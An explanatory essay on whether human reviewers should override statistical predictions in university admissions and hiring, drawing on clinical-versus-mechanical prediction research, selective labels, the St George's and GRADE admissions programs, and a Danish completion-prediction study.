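# Letting human reviewers override statistical predictions in admissions and other high-stakes selection

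## What it means to override a statistical prediction

Universities, employers and public bodies use statistical models to predict how applicants will do, and they usually let a person change the result. A statistical model, or formula, is any fixed rule that turns an applicant's recorded information into a prediction in the same way for everyone, whether it is a weighted sum of two marks or a machine-learning system. The reviewer is the person who reads the application and may depart from the model's recommendation, and an override is a decision that goes against that recommendation. The arrangement is common. Virginia Tech recently announced an admissions process that uses both human essay readers and an AI-supported scoring system, with trained staff making the final decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys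 in which roughly half of higher-education admissions offices already used AI tools by 2023. The dispute over whether the person or the formula should decide is much older. The earliest test known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, dates from 1928. It compared a simple tally of 21 facts about each Illinois prisoner with the opinions of three prison psychiatrists on who would succeed on parole.

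Suppose a university programme has 1,000 applicants for 100 places. A model predicts each applicant's first-year grades from school marks and an admission test, ranks everyone by the prediction, and recommends the top 100. A reviewer reads the file of the applicant ranked 104th and wants to admit that person anyway.

A place may matter to applicant 104 for decades. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, a review of American research, notes that the benefits of a degree are larger for graduates of more selective colleges, and that top banks, law firms and consultancies give outsized weight to Ivy League credentials when they hire. But there are only 100 places, so someone else loses one, by default applicant 100, whose file the reviewer may not have open. One such exchange hardly matters to the university, but thirty would mean that almost a third of the class came from outside the model's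 list.

### Combining information in the head or by rule

In holistic judgement, a reviewer thinks over the evidence, perhaps discusses it in a committee, and reaches a conclusion. Psychologists also call this clinical judgement, because the early debate was largely about clinicians. The alternative is mechanical combination, in which a fixed rule combines the same information in the same way every time. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study by Sarbin that used both methods. An equation predicted college freshmen's grades from an aptitude test score and the high school record. Counsellors predicted the same grades from those two figures plus interest and personality inventories, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, a preliminary interviewer's notes and their own interview.

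Statistical and holistic prediction differ in how they combine information, though people often think the difference is between hard numbers and soft impressions. A reviewer who looks only at test scores but combines them by judgement is still predicting holistically. A formula can also use impressions as inputs. For example, Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy added up 30 ratings, including some highly speculative psychiatric judgements about character.

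In the running example the formula could be:

score = 0.6 × school marks + 0.4 × test result

Both inputs are in standard deviations above the average applicant. Applicant 104 has 1.30 for marks and 0.80 for the test, which gives 1.10. Applicant 100 has 1.00 and 1.30, which gives 1.12.

*Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to use a reviewer's opinion, which Sawyer distinguished in 1966. In clinical synthesis, the reviewer sees the file and the model's prediction, then makes the final judgement. The reviewer decides how much weight to give applicant 104's prediction of 1.10, and may weight predictions differently from one file to the next. In mechanical synthesis, the reviewer's rating enters the formula with a fixed weight, and the formula gives the final result. Suppose reviewers rate every applicant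 from −2 to +2 and the weight is 0.2. A rating of +1 raises applicant 104's score to 1.30, and whether that is enough depends on how reviewers rated applicants with similar scores. An applicant with a score of 0.50 would reach only 0.90 with the highest rating, and would still miss out.

Neumann and colleagues class clinical synthesis, unlike mechanical synthesis, as holistic because its last step happens in someone's head. An override is therefore a product of clinical synthesis, because the reviewer has seen the recommendation and decided against it. The selective American university that Lee and colleagues studied worked this way in 2021–2022. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, but they made the decisions, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. A similar practice was already widespread in hiring by 1987. In a survey of 163 industrial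 psychologists that year, which Neumann and colleagues cite, 41.8% used clinical synthesis, 2.5% used a purely mechanical method, and the rest combined all the information in their heads.

Many practitioners say that they "use both" methods and that the two complement each other, but Grove and Meehl think this avoids the question of which to follow when they disagree. If an equation predicts that an applicant called Jones will do well in dental school, and the dean's committee predicts from the same facts that Jones will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject Jones. Each method can improve the other over time, for instance when a committee's insight becomes a new variable in the equation. The school must still choose between the two forecasts when it decides on Jones, and a waiting list only postpones that choice. Averaging the forecasts would settle the case, but averaging is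 itself a fixed rule, so the committee would then be using mechanical synthesis.

### How good the prediction is, and what lies outside it

The criterion is the later outcome that selection tries to predict, which is first-year grades here and may be completion or job performance elsewhere. Institutions predict it because they must decide before it exists. A bank, for example, must decide whether to lend before it knows who will repay. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* separates this prediction step from the decision step, in which an institution uses predictions to allocate places or loans. Reviewers can intervene at either step. A change to the predicted score is an adjustment, and it may or may not change the decision. Raising applicant 104's score from 1.10 to 1.15 changes the decision, but raising applicant 40's by the same 0.05 does not.

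Predictive validity is the correlation between prediction and criterion. A validity of 0 means the predictions are useless, and 1 means they order and space people perfectly. Grove and Meehl count a difference between .50 and .57 as just big enough to matter in practice, and equate it with getting 60% of yes-or-no forecasts right instead of 50%. Validity is measured across a whole set of predictions, so a university can learn very little about a reviewer from one admitted student who does brilliantly.

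Validity also determines how much an override puts at risk. For a simple linear prediction:

expected difference in grades = validity × difference in score × spread of grades

Here the difference in score is measured in standard deviations, and the spread is the standard deviation of grades. If the validity is .50, grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a four-point scale, and scores follow a bell curve, the expected grades of applicants 100 and 104 differ by less than a hundredth of a point. That is hardly any reason to prefer one to the other. Applicant 400's expected grades are about 0.3 points lower than applicant 100's. An override right at the cut-off therefore lowers expected grades by almost nothing, even if the reviewer's reasons are poor, but a reviewer needs good evidence to justify one far down the list.

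The reviewer might have private information, meaning something relevant that the model does not have. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, this information came from essays, recommendation letters and applicants' backgrounds. A letter might explain that applicant 104's marks fell in the term when a parent died. Such information need not stay private, since someone can code whatever a document records and add it to the formula.

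The extreme case is the broken leg, an example the psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1954. A sociologist's formula for predicting who goes to the cinema gives Professor X a probability of .84 of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still rely on the .84, because the injury is decisive and too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula. Grove and Meehl also accept that, although each kind of rare fact may appear in very few files, there are many kinds, so a sizeable group of files could contain one of them.

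They do not accept that this justifies much overriding in ordinary selection. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone agrees that it will keep a person home for the evening. Admissions reviewers are seldom this certain of both a fact and its effect. A data error comes close. If a school reports marks out of 20 and a clerk enters them as marks out of 100, the prediction is worthless and anybody can verify why. The effect of a parent's death is harder to judge. The death may be beyond doubt, but reviewers can only guess how far it lowered the applicant's marks and how far they will recover.

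### Why reviewers depart from the model

Reviewers can have reasons to override a prediction other than knowing a fact that the model lacks. A reviewer may weigh the same facts differently, for example by trusting school marks more than tests, which would put applicant 104 ahead of applicant 100. Or the reviewer may have a goal that was not built into the model, such as keeping a promise to take more students from rural schools.

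Grove and Meehl suspect that most disagreements arise because reviewers weight information differently from the model and apply their own weights inconsistently from file to file. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports signs of something similar among judges deciding whom to release before trial, who seemed to treat noise as signal. This matters for the broken-leg case. Reviewer and model are right equally often where they agree, so reviewers who were right in most of their disagreements would beat the model overall. Comparative studies usually find that formulas predict at least as well as reviewers, and in those cases overrides taken together cannot be right more often than they are wrong.

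A minority of overrides may still be good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer and a model disagree about whether 100 particular students will pass the first year. In 10 cases the reviewer has found a special fact, like a broken leg, and is right in 9. In the other 90 the reviewer has only weighed the same facts differently, and is right in 36. The reviewer is then right about 45 students and the model about 55, so banning all overrides beats allowing them all. But a rule that allowed only the 10 special cases would get 63 right, 9 from the reviewer and 54 from the model. Grove and Meehl saw this possibility and recommended a high threshold for going against the formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it. In practice, reviewers do not always know which kind of case they have, and can easily mistake a strong feeling about a file for a special fact.

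Overrides that serve a goal other than the one the model predicts need different treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a model of overall crime risk leaves out a judge's concern about violent crime in particular or about racial inequity. Lee and colleagues describe admissions officers as putting together a class that has to serve several competing aims, and no single ranking of merit settles who belongs in it. If a reviewer admits applicant 104 to keep the promise about rural schools, lower first-year grades would not show that the decision was a mistake. It matters more whether the university holds that goal or only the reviewer does. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, warn that front-line staff who disagree with a system's goals may ignore its output. A steady run of overrides in one direction may therefore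 mean that the university has never settled what its goals are.

An override does not by itself show why the reviewer made it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang describe it as an open question whether overrides add valuable private information or bring back human biases and mistakes.

### The missing outcomes

Later outcomes would help to answer that, but the university sees only some of them. Whether the reviewer follows the ranking and admits applicant 100 or overrides it and admits applicant 104, the university never finds out how the rejected applicant would have done. This is called the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. *Performative Prediction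 with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) lists school and job admissions among the affected decisions, along with loans and medical tests.

This gap distorts what people learn from experience, because the university's records show when an admitted student struggles but not when a rejected applicant would have done well. A reviewer can point to applicant 104's good grades, but the comparison that would test the override is missing. The gap also affects models. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a model retrained only on the people it accepted can end up as far as its settings allow from the model that complete outcomes would produce, even if the applicants themselves never change. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

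### Validity, fairness and perceived autonomy

One can judge a procedure that allows overrides by its validity, its fairness, and the autonomy reviewers perceive. Validity is how well the final selections match the criterion. Fairness concerns how places and mistakes fall across groups of applicants. Perceived autonomy is how far reviewers feel that the decision is theirs. It matters in practice because reviewers tend to dislike fixed formulas, and a formula can't improve selection if they refuse to use it. *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* starts from the conflict that mechanical rules predict better, but decision makers are more willing to use them when they keep some say.

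Suppose the university lets reviewers fill 30 of the 100 places. They will probably feel more in charge than if they only supplied ratings to a formula. If they choose less well than the model would have, average grades fall. Their choices could make admissions more or less fair, and Lee and colleagues describe real cases of both. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County narrowed the gap between Black and white children that the algorithm alone would have produced. Judges in Kentucky overrode recommended bail terms more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

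The conflict remains even without reviewers. Klasik reports that fixed formulas admit less racially diverse classes than holistic review does, and that policies based only on academic factors admit students who earn less in the long run. Lower earnings count against such a policy's validity if the criterion is earnings, but not if it is first-year grades.

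## Deciding what the model should predict

Suppose the reviewer admits applicant 104 in place of applicant 100, and suppose the university could see how both would have done, which it never can in practice. Applicant 104 averages 3.1 in the first year and goes on to graduate. Applicant 100 would have averaged 3.4 and left in the second year. If the university wants its model to predict first-year grades, the override led to a result 0.3 points lower. If it wants to predict completion, the override gained it a graduate. If it wants to predict what the admissions committee would have done, neither outcome matters, only whether earlier committees admitted people like applicant 104.

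Because the reviewer did the same thing each time, nobody can call the override an error until the university has decided what the model should predict, which is called its target. In admissions, the main choice is between predicting past selection decisions and predicting later outcomes.

### Past decisions or later outcomes

To build a model of past decisions, the university labels old application files "admitted" or "rejected" and fits a formula that predicts those labels from the information in each file. The data are easy to get because every past applicant received a decision, so there is no selective labels problem and last year's files are ready to use. Applicant 104's score estimates the chance that the old committee would have admitted the applicant.

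To train a model that predicts outcomes, the university labels the file of each student it admitted with a later result, such as a grade average or a completed degree. It has to wait a year for first-year grades and at least three for a bachelor's degree, so a model that predicts completion always learns from students who applied several years ago.

Developers probably choose past decisions as the thing to predict partly because they are convenient. At the selective American university described earlier, officers saw a score from a model trained on past admissions decisions. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims proposed using such a model instead of test scores to sort applications for review.

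The meaning of a disagreement between reviewer and model depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts outcomes, a reviewer who overrides it to admit applicant 104 is forecasting that this person will do better than the model suggests, and the results of many such students can show whether the reviewer's forecasts are any good. If it predicts what past reviewers would have decided, the override is only a departure from precedent. The departure may be a lapse, for instance if a tired reviewer has become stricter than colleagues, and catching lapses is a sensible use for such a model. Or the reviewer may have noticed something that past reviewers got wrong. Good grades for applicant 104 would not show that the model had failed, because it never forecast grades. If the university retrains the model on each year's decisions, enough overrides in one direction will change its recommendations.

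### A program that matched the selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, set out to automate the first reading of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them before interview. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interview. Franglen studied how the assessors chose applicants and wrote a program to mimic them. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

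Franglen had also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. The program applied the assessors' own standard to every applicant, and that standard included race and sex. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Low scores were better, and a non-European name could add 15 points, while being a woman added 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986 when he passed an office where an administrator was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter the same application twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

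Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted the allegations of bias as proven. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

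Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already there. Judged by its target, the program worked very well, and its close match with the panel persuaded the school that it could replace the assessors. If one assessor had insisted on interviewing the woman with 37 points, the comparison would have recorded a disagreement, which Franglen could have attributed to a fault in the program or to an inconsistent assessor. When some staff later noticed the weights for name and birthplace, Franglen replied that they came from data on earlier admissions and made only a marginal difference. His reply explained where the weights came from but gave no reason to want them in the program.

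A model of past decisions can still be useful as an audit. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to the United Kingdom's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get in even after the researchers allowed for qualifications, and surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. The researchers used much the same statistics as Franglen, but to find out how selectors were choosing applicants rather than to keep choosing them the same way, as St George's did.

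### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin also wanted to save time. Applications to its doctoral programme had almost tripled since the early 1990s, and it still gave every file at least two full reviews. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes the system they built. They fitted a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, to 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 and the committee's decisions on them. GRADE then estimated the probability that the committee would admit each of the 588 applicants in 2013 and turned it into a score from 0 to 5, like the reviewers' scores.

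The score determined how closely reviewers read a file. The 148 applicants who scored between 3.83 and 4.4 got a full review. The 27 who scored higher and the 413 who scored 3.83 or lower got a quick check, which took about a fifth as long. In this check, a reviewer looked mainly for information the model lacked, such as publications, awards and the standing of the people who wrote the letters. A reviewer who disagreed with the score did a full review and entered a new score, which replaced GRADE's. Full reviews per applicant fell by 71% compared with 2011. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours instead of the roughly 549 the old process would have needed, a saving of 74%.

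This target treats the committee's decision as the correct answer, regardless of how students later perform. If a reviewer found a good publication in a low-scoring file, GRADE's prediction counted as a mistake if the committee admitted the applicant and as correct if it did not. GRADE's predictions matched 87.1% of the 2013 decisions, but the paper points out that rejecting everybody would have matched 84.4%. The committee also saw the scores when it made those decisions. The figures show that GRADE saved a lot of faculty time, but not whether the department ended up with better doctoral students.

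A model of past decisions also reflects the circumstances in which they were made. GRADE scored applicants in machine learning and robotics lower because the department received many well-qualified applicants in those areas and had turned many away. The lower scores reflected the limited number of places rather than applicant quality. If the department had then hired several new machine learning professors, a reviewer who overrode these scores would have been correcting for an old shortage of places. The committee handled part of this problem outside the model by asking faculty how many students each area needed and setting a separate cut-off for each.

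The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and announced the decision on Twitter that December, while GRADE's makers were giving a talk about it and a critic's posts were circulating. The tweet, reproduced in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), cited the potential to encode bias into such systems. A later statement gave a different reason, that changes in the data and software had made GRADE too difficult to maintain.

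GRADE's makers answered the charge of bias by saying that it only replicated the committee's decisions, and that when they added gender and ethnicity as inputs, the model gave them no weight. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that other parts of the file, such as the name of a women's college, could carry the same information. I think the critics are right, because a zero weight shows only that gender and ethnicity added nothing once the model had the other inputs. The makers' defence also depends on the committee having chosen well. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, objected that GRADE built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013.

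### Predicting completion in Denmark

A model can be built to predict outcomes instead of selectors' choices. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) tested such a model on admissions across Denmark in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*. Danes apply to a particular programme at a particular institution, and each programme can fill places from two separate rankings. Quota 1 ranks all applicants by high school grade average. In Quota 2, which is voluntary, staff (usually faculty members) rank applicants on criteria such as CVs, essays, work experience and grades.

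The researchers chose programme completion as their target. Between 25% and 30% of Danish students drop out, teaching is expensive for the state, and part of a programme's funding depends on completion. Danish students also pay no fees and generally receive financial support, so they have less reason to leave voluntarily than students elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that some people benefit from a degree they never finish.

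They used national registers covering 2006 to 2017, training the models on the years up to 2016 and testing them on 2017. The main models used only school grades, broken down by subject, and the programme each student entered. The measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that, given a random student who finished and a random student who did not, the model ranks the one who finished higher. Random ranking would score 50%. Grade average and programme together reached 64.6% at best. A logistic regression with the detailed grades reached 68.5%, and a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, reached 69.6%. So even a simple model was clearly better than the grade average, but it would still misorder about three in ten such pairs.

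Staff rank applicants only within a programme, so an overall AUC can't be calculated for their judgement. The researchers instead compared staff rankings with the models' rankings by simulating a 10% cut in places, inspired by one that Denmark had recently enacted. For each ranking, they identified which students admitted in 2017 would have been left out and counted how many of them went on to graduate, with a lower count indicating a better ranking.

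| How the students got in | Number left out | Graduated, if the existing ranking chose | Graduated, if logistic regression chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average (Quota 1) | 3,470 | 55.4% | 45.6% |
| Staff ranking (Quota 2) | 555 | 64.5% | 58.0% |

Across both quotas, the logistic regression would have kept 377 more future graduates, which Nielsen and colleagues value at about $86 million a year in extra tax revenue. Only 36 of them come from Quota 2, where the model replaces human judgement. The rest come from replacing a crude formula, the grade average, with a better one. The model's advantage also shrinks when more than the lowest-ranked fifth of students are cut.

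The simulation only removes students who had been admitted, so the researchers knew every outcome they needed. They point out that it therefore provides no evidence about applicants whom the programmes rejected. A programme could use the result to decide whom to drop if it had to shrink, but not to judge an override that admits someone like applicant 104.

The 6.5-point gap in Quota 2 shows that staff rankings were worse at identifying who would finish, but staff made mistakes only if they were supposed to select for finishing. Denmark introduced the quota to widen access, and each institution sets its own criteria within the law. Staff who ranked a promising applicant from a vocational school above a safer one may have known that the first was more likely to drop out.

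According to the study's abstract, the improvement comes with "reduced human oversight and lower transparency". How much transparency a university loses depends on the model. Anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression, whereas current methods for explaining a transformer can give inconsistent answers. Using the transformer would mean another 136 graduates, worth about $31 million a year. Oversight is harder than it looks with either model, because raising one applicant's ranking lowers another's, and a person who checks predictions one at a time will miss part of that effect.

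The researchers also estimated that keeping human overrides would cost $15.6 million a year. They took a rate of 18% from a study of bail judges and multiplied it by the 377 graduates and by $230,000 per graduate. The calculation assumes that every override loses the model's average advantage, which rules out any gain from a reviewer's private information. Nielsen and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain. It is best read as the cost of overrides if reviewers choose no better than the existing rankings do, and a university would want to find out whether that is true.

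### Overrides that correct the target

Few universities admit students only to raise a completion rate. A reviewer who overrides a model to keep a promise to rural schools, for example, is correcting its target and can still accept its prediction. Discussing GRADE, Rolston said that someone can check whether a model has sorted pictures of dogs correctly, but that with decisions about people "there's no obvious correct answer".

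Some goals also concern the class as a whole. Dong, Garg and Dean, in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, give the example of a music programme that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. Cellists are scarce, so the director admits all of them, turns away some violinists and fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the director admits that cellist and a previously rejected violinist in place of two bassists, even though the violinist's file hasn't changed. Dong and colleagues prove that a model which scores applicants one by one and admits the highest scorers can reproduce a selection rule only if the rule amounts to a single fixed ranking of all possible applicants, so it cannot reproduce the director's rule.

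Whether a reviewer has a reason to admit applicant 104 can also depend on who else is selected. Suppose the university has promised 15 places to students from rural schools, and the model's top 100 includes only 12 of them. Admitting applicant 104, who is from a rural school, would help keep the promise. If the top 100 had included 20 rural students, the reviewer would not have this reason to admit the applicant.

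This is a good argument against ranking everyone on one predicted outcome, but a weaker one for human discretion. The director's rule is fixed, and a computer could follow it if someone wrote it down. Dong and colleagues note that New York City's education department does something like this when it simulates its high schools' known selection rules to estimate applicants' chances.

Defenders of formulas have a stronger reply, which is that an unstated goal can justify any override if it is valued highly enough. Admitting applicant 104 lowers expected grades so little that it makes sense if one more rural student is worth 0.01 grade points to the university. Admitting applicant 400 makes sense if one is worth more than 0.3. If applicant 400 turns out not to be from a rural school, the reviewer can cite leadership instead. When reviewers can choose the goal after reading the file, no result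 can show that an override was a mistake.

St George's assessors could have described their preferences as a concern for good communication with patients. Lowry and Macpherson consider a similar goal, a good command of English, and reject it as an excuse because everyone who applied on the standard form would have met it. They could test this goal only because it was definite. IEEE Spectrum adds that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught because it had put its biases into a program, where the Commission could find them.

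The reply works against unstated goals, but a university can still legitimately have several goals. It can meet the objection by stating them before reviewers open the files, without quantifying them all. Even if a goal is stated loosely, decisions can be checked for consistency with it. If a reviewer admits rural applicant 400 and passes over rural applicant 150, whose file is otherwise similar, the promise to rural schools cannot justify both choices. With enough decisions, an audit like the one by McManus and colleagues can uncover preferences that reviewers never wrote down, though by then the rejected applicants have gone elsewhere.

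### Where to put the other goals

Once a university has named a goal and checked that anti-discrimination law allows it, the designer can add it to the formula. A bonus of 0.05 for rural schools would lift applicant 104 past applicant 100. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, tested a formula with several goals on 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They predicted each applicant's ratings for academics, leadership, service and receptiveness, the four parts of the programme's rubric. They then combined the ratings using the programme's weights and picked the applicants with the highest totals on a scale from 4 to 20. The classes chosen this way averaged 15.5 when the predictions left out admission test scores and 15.7 when they included them. The people the programme actually admitted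 averaged 14.9.

That comparison favours the formula, since it scores both the officers and the formula on the measure that the formula maximises. Officers may have been balancing the class in ways the rubric leaves out. The leadership and service ratings also came from models of how officers had rated other applicants, so those parts of the target reflect officers' past judgements. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a formula can handle only grades. If the formula already includes a goal, a reviewer who overrides the formula to serve that goal counts it twice.

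A bonus does not guarantee a particular number of rural students. If the university has promised a number, it can reserve places, much as GRADE's users did with a separate cut-off for each research area. Suppose the next three rural applicants after the 12 in the top 100 are ranked 104th, 131st and 190th. They would replace the three lowest-ranked students from other schools. If those students are ranked 98th to 100th, the total loss under the earlier formula is about 0.18 grade points, which lowers the class average by less than 0.002. The university can calculate this in advance and decide whether the promise is worth it. In a year with few rural applicants, filling the last reserved place could cause a much larger loss.

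The remaining option is to leave the goal to reviewers. This suits aims that the university can describe but has no data on, such as finding people who would revive a neglected student newspaper. This arrangement is the easiest to set up, but its results are the hardest to check. Suppose a reviewer admits applicant 104, who later gets poor grades. Those grades are evidence against the reviewer's judgement if the reason for admission was that a bereavement had lowered the applicant's marks, but not if the reason was the newspaper. The university can know which reason applied only if the reviewer wrote it down at the time.

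## Comparing reviewers with the formula on the same applicants

Once the university has settled on first-year grades as its target, it can test whether its reviewers or its formula predicts them better. It gives both the same files, records their predictions, waits a year and correlates each set with the grades. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 tests of this kind and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. People did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) points out that these were medical and psychological predictions, so the result may not carry over to other fields. For admissions and hiring, the main evidence comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel,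 Klieger and colleagues, 2013).

### Twenty-five samples of students and workers

Kuncel and colleagues found 17 studies, with 25 samples in total, that compared how well a formula and human judges predicted the same outcome. The judges included admissions committees, counsellors and staff at assessment centres, where employers put candidates through a series of exercises. They usually had at least the information that went into the formula, and often more. In a 1964 study by Watley and Vance, for instance, counsellors predicting college grades also knew each student's age, high school and intended major. Their predictions had a validity of .54, compared with .61 for the formula's.

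| Outcome | Samples | Judgement | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The other academic outcomes were faculty evaluations, comprehensive examinations and completing a degree. Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though sometimes by very little. For example, in one of the two groups in Sarbin's 1943 study, the correlation was .69 for the counsellors and .70 for the equation.

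The last column adjusts for a weakness in many of these studies. When researchers choose the weights that best fit one group of people, the formula partly fits chance features of that group, and it will do worse on the next one. In an extreme case, a 1974 study by Huck, a formula with six kinds of input reached .78 for job performance in a sample of only 35 women. The main column estimates how well the formulas would do if researchers had unlimited data for setting the weights. The strictest estimate assumes that an institution takes the weights from the original sample and never improves them. Under that assumption, the formula's lead disappears for advancement and for the other academic outcomes. A university that refits its formula every year should fall between these two estimates.

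Overfitting cannot explain all of the formula's lead, because in eight of the samples the researchers gave every input the same weight and so had nothing to fit. The formula still did better in all eight, by .07 to .17. All eight come from workplaces, though, so they are better evidence about hiring than about admissions.

The near-tie for other academic outcomes depends heavily on one small study. Robertson and Hall (1964) is the only sample in which judgement predicted better than the formula, with correlations of .74 for faculty ratings of graduate students and .54 for the formula. The faculty also had one kind of information that the formula lacked. But with only 38 students, a true correlation of .54 could easily be measured as anything from about .27 to .73. Without this sample, the average for judgement, which comes from only 161 people in total, falls from .46 to about .38, and the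 formula's hardly changes. The faculty may have known something useful about their students, but it would take a larger study to find out.

### From validity to the quality of the class

A difference between .58 and .48 is hard to picture, but it converts easily into the quality of an admitted class. If scores follow a bell curve, then

average outcome of those admitted = validity × average score of those admitted

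with both averages in standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. When the university admits the top 100 of 1,000, their average score is 1.755, whoever or whatever produced the ranking. At a validity of .58, the class will average 1.755 × .58 = 1.02 standard deviations above the applicant mean in first-year grades. At .48 it will average 0.84. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as before, choosing by judgement costs each student's expected grade about a tenth of a point.

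Of the 100 applicants who would have earned the best grades, a lottery would admit about 10, judgement at .48 about 31, and the formula at .58 about 37. Both methods are far better than chance but still miss most of the best students.

A formula can improve selection even when its validity is low, though people who run admissions sometimes treat low validity as a reason not to use one. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, quotes a dean who learned that a formula correlated about .4 with later faculty ratings and the admissions committee about .2. The dean responded, "Twice nothing is nothing." In a programme that admits one applicant in ten, however, the formula would select a class averaging 0.70 standard deviations above the applicant mean on those ratings, compared with 0.35 for the committee. Dawes also objected to the dean's assumption that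 somebody could predict the remaining variation. Much of what happens to bright people of about 20 depends on luck, which no method can predict from their files.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. It also applies the averages from the meta-analysis to a full pool of applicants, although many of the studies could follow only people who had already been selected. Validities are usually higher in a full pool.

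### Judges who had the scores in front of them

Most of these studies compare a formula with people who worked without it. Overrides involve clinical synthesis, in which people see the formula's prediction before making their own. Kuncel and colleagues classify two of their samples as clinical synthesis, both from a 1999 master's thesis by Kuncel. Each sample covered 270 people, and the formula was a simple average of measures of ability, personality and performance in assessment exercises. The formula correlated .31 with job performance and .37 with advancement, compared with .20 and .23 for the judges' predictions.

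A much larger study, done for the United States Navy and published in 1947, also came close to clinical synthesis, although it didn't use the term. Interviewers could look at each person's aptitude scores while forming their own opinion. Among 3,246 people, the scores correlated .50 with later grades, while the interviewers' ratings correlated .41. Interviewers would have matched the scores' accuracy by simply copying them, so whatever they added or changed after talking to people made their predictions worse on balance.

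The university cannot learn from these samples whether seeing the scores helped the judges, because nobody in them judged the same people without scores. The samples also do not include which predictions the judges departed from, or by how much. Finding that out requires field studies of actual overrides.

### Why judgement loses

Psychologists analyse such results with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It treats each piece of information in the file, called a cue, as part of a lens through which the judge looks at the future outcome. One can fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the cues, and another that predicts the judge's own ratings from the same cues. Comparing the two separates the ways in which a judge can go wrong:

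judge's validity = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

- Re is predictability, the validity of the best weighted sum of the cues.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It falls when the judge gives cues the wrong weights.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula that describes them. It falls when the judge's weights change from file to file.
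- C is leftover insight. It is positive if the judge tends to depart upwards from the usual weights for people who go on to do better than the cues suggest.

A reviewer who weights the same information inconsistently can reverse the order of the two applicants at the cut-off. Applicant 104 has 1.30 for school marks and 0.80 for the test, and applicant 100 has 1.00 and 1.30. Suppose a reviewer gives marks a weight of 0.7 and the test 0.3 in the morning, which puts applicant 104 ahead by 1.15 to 1.09. In the afternoon the reviewer weights them equally, and applicant 100 leads by 1.15 to 1.05. Each weighting is defensible, but if the reviewer switches between them without a reason, who gets the place depends partly on the time of day.

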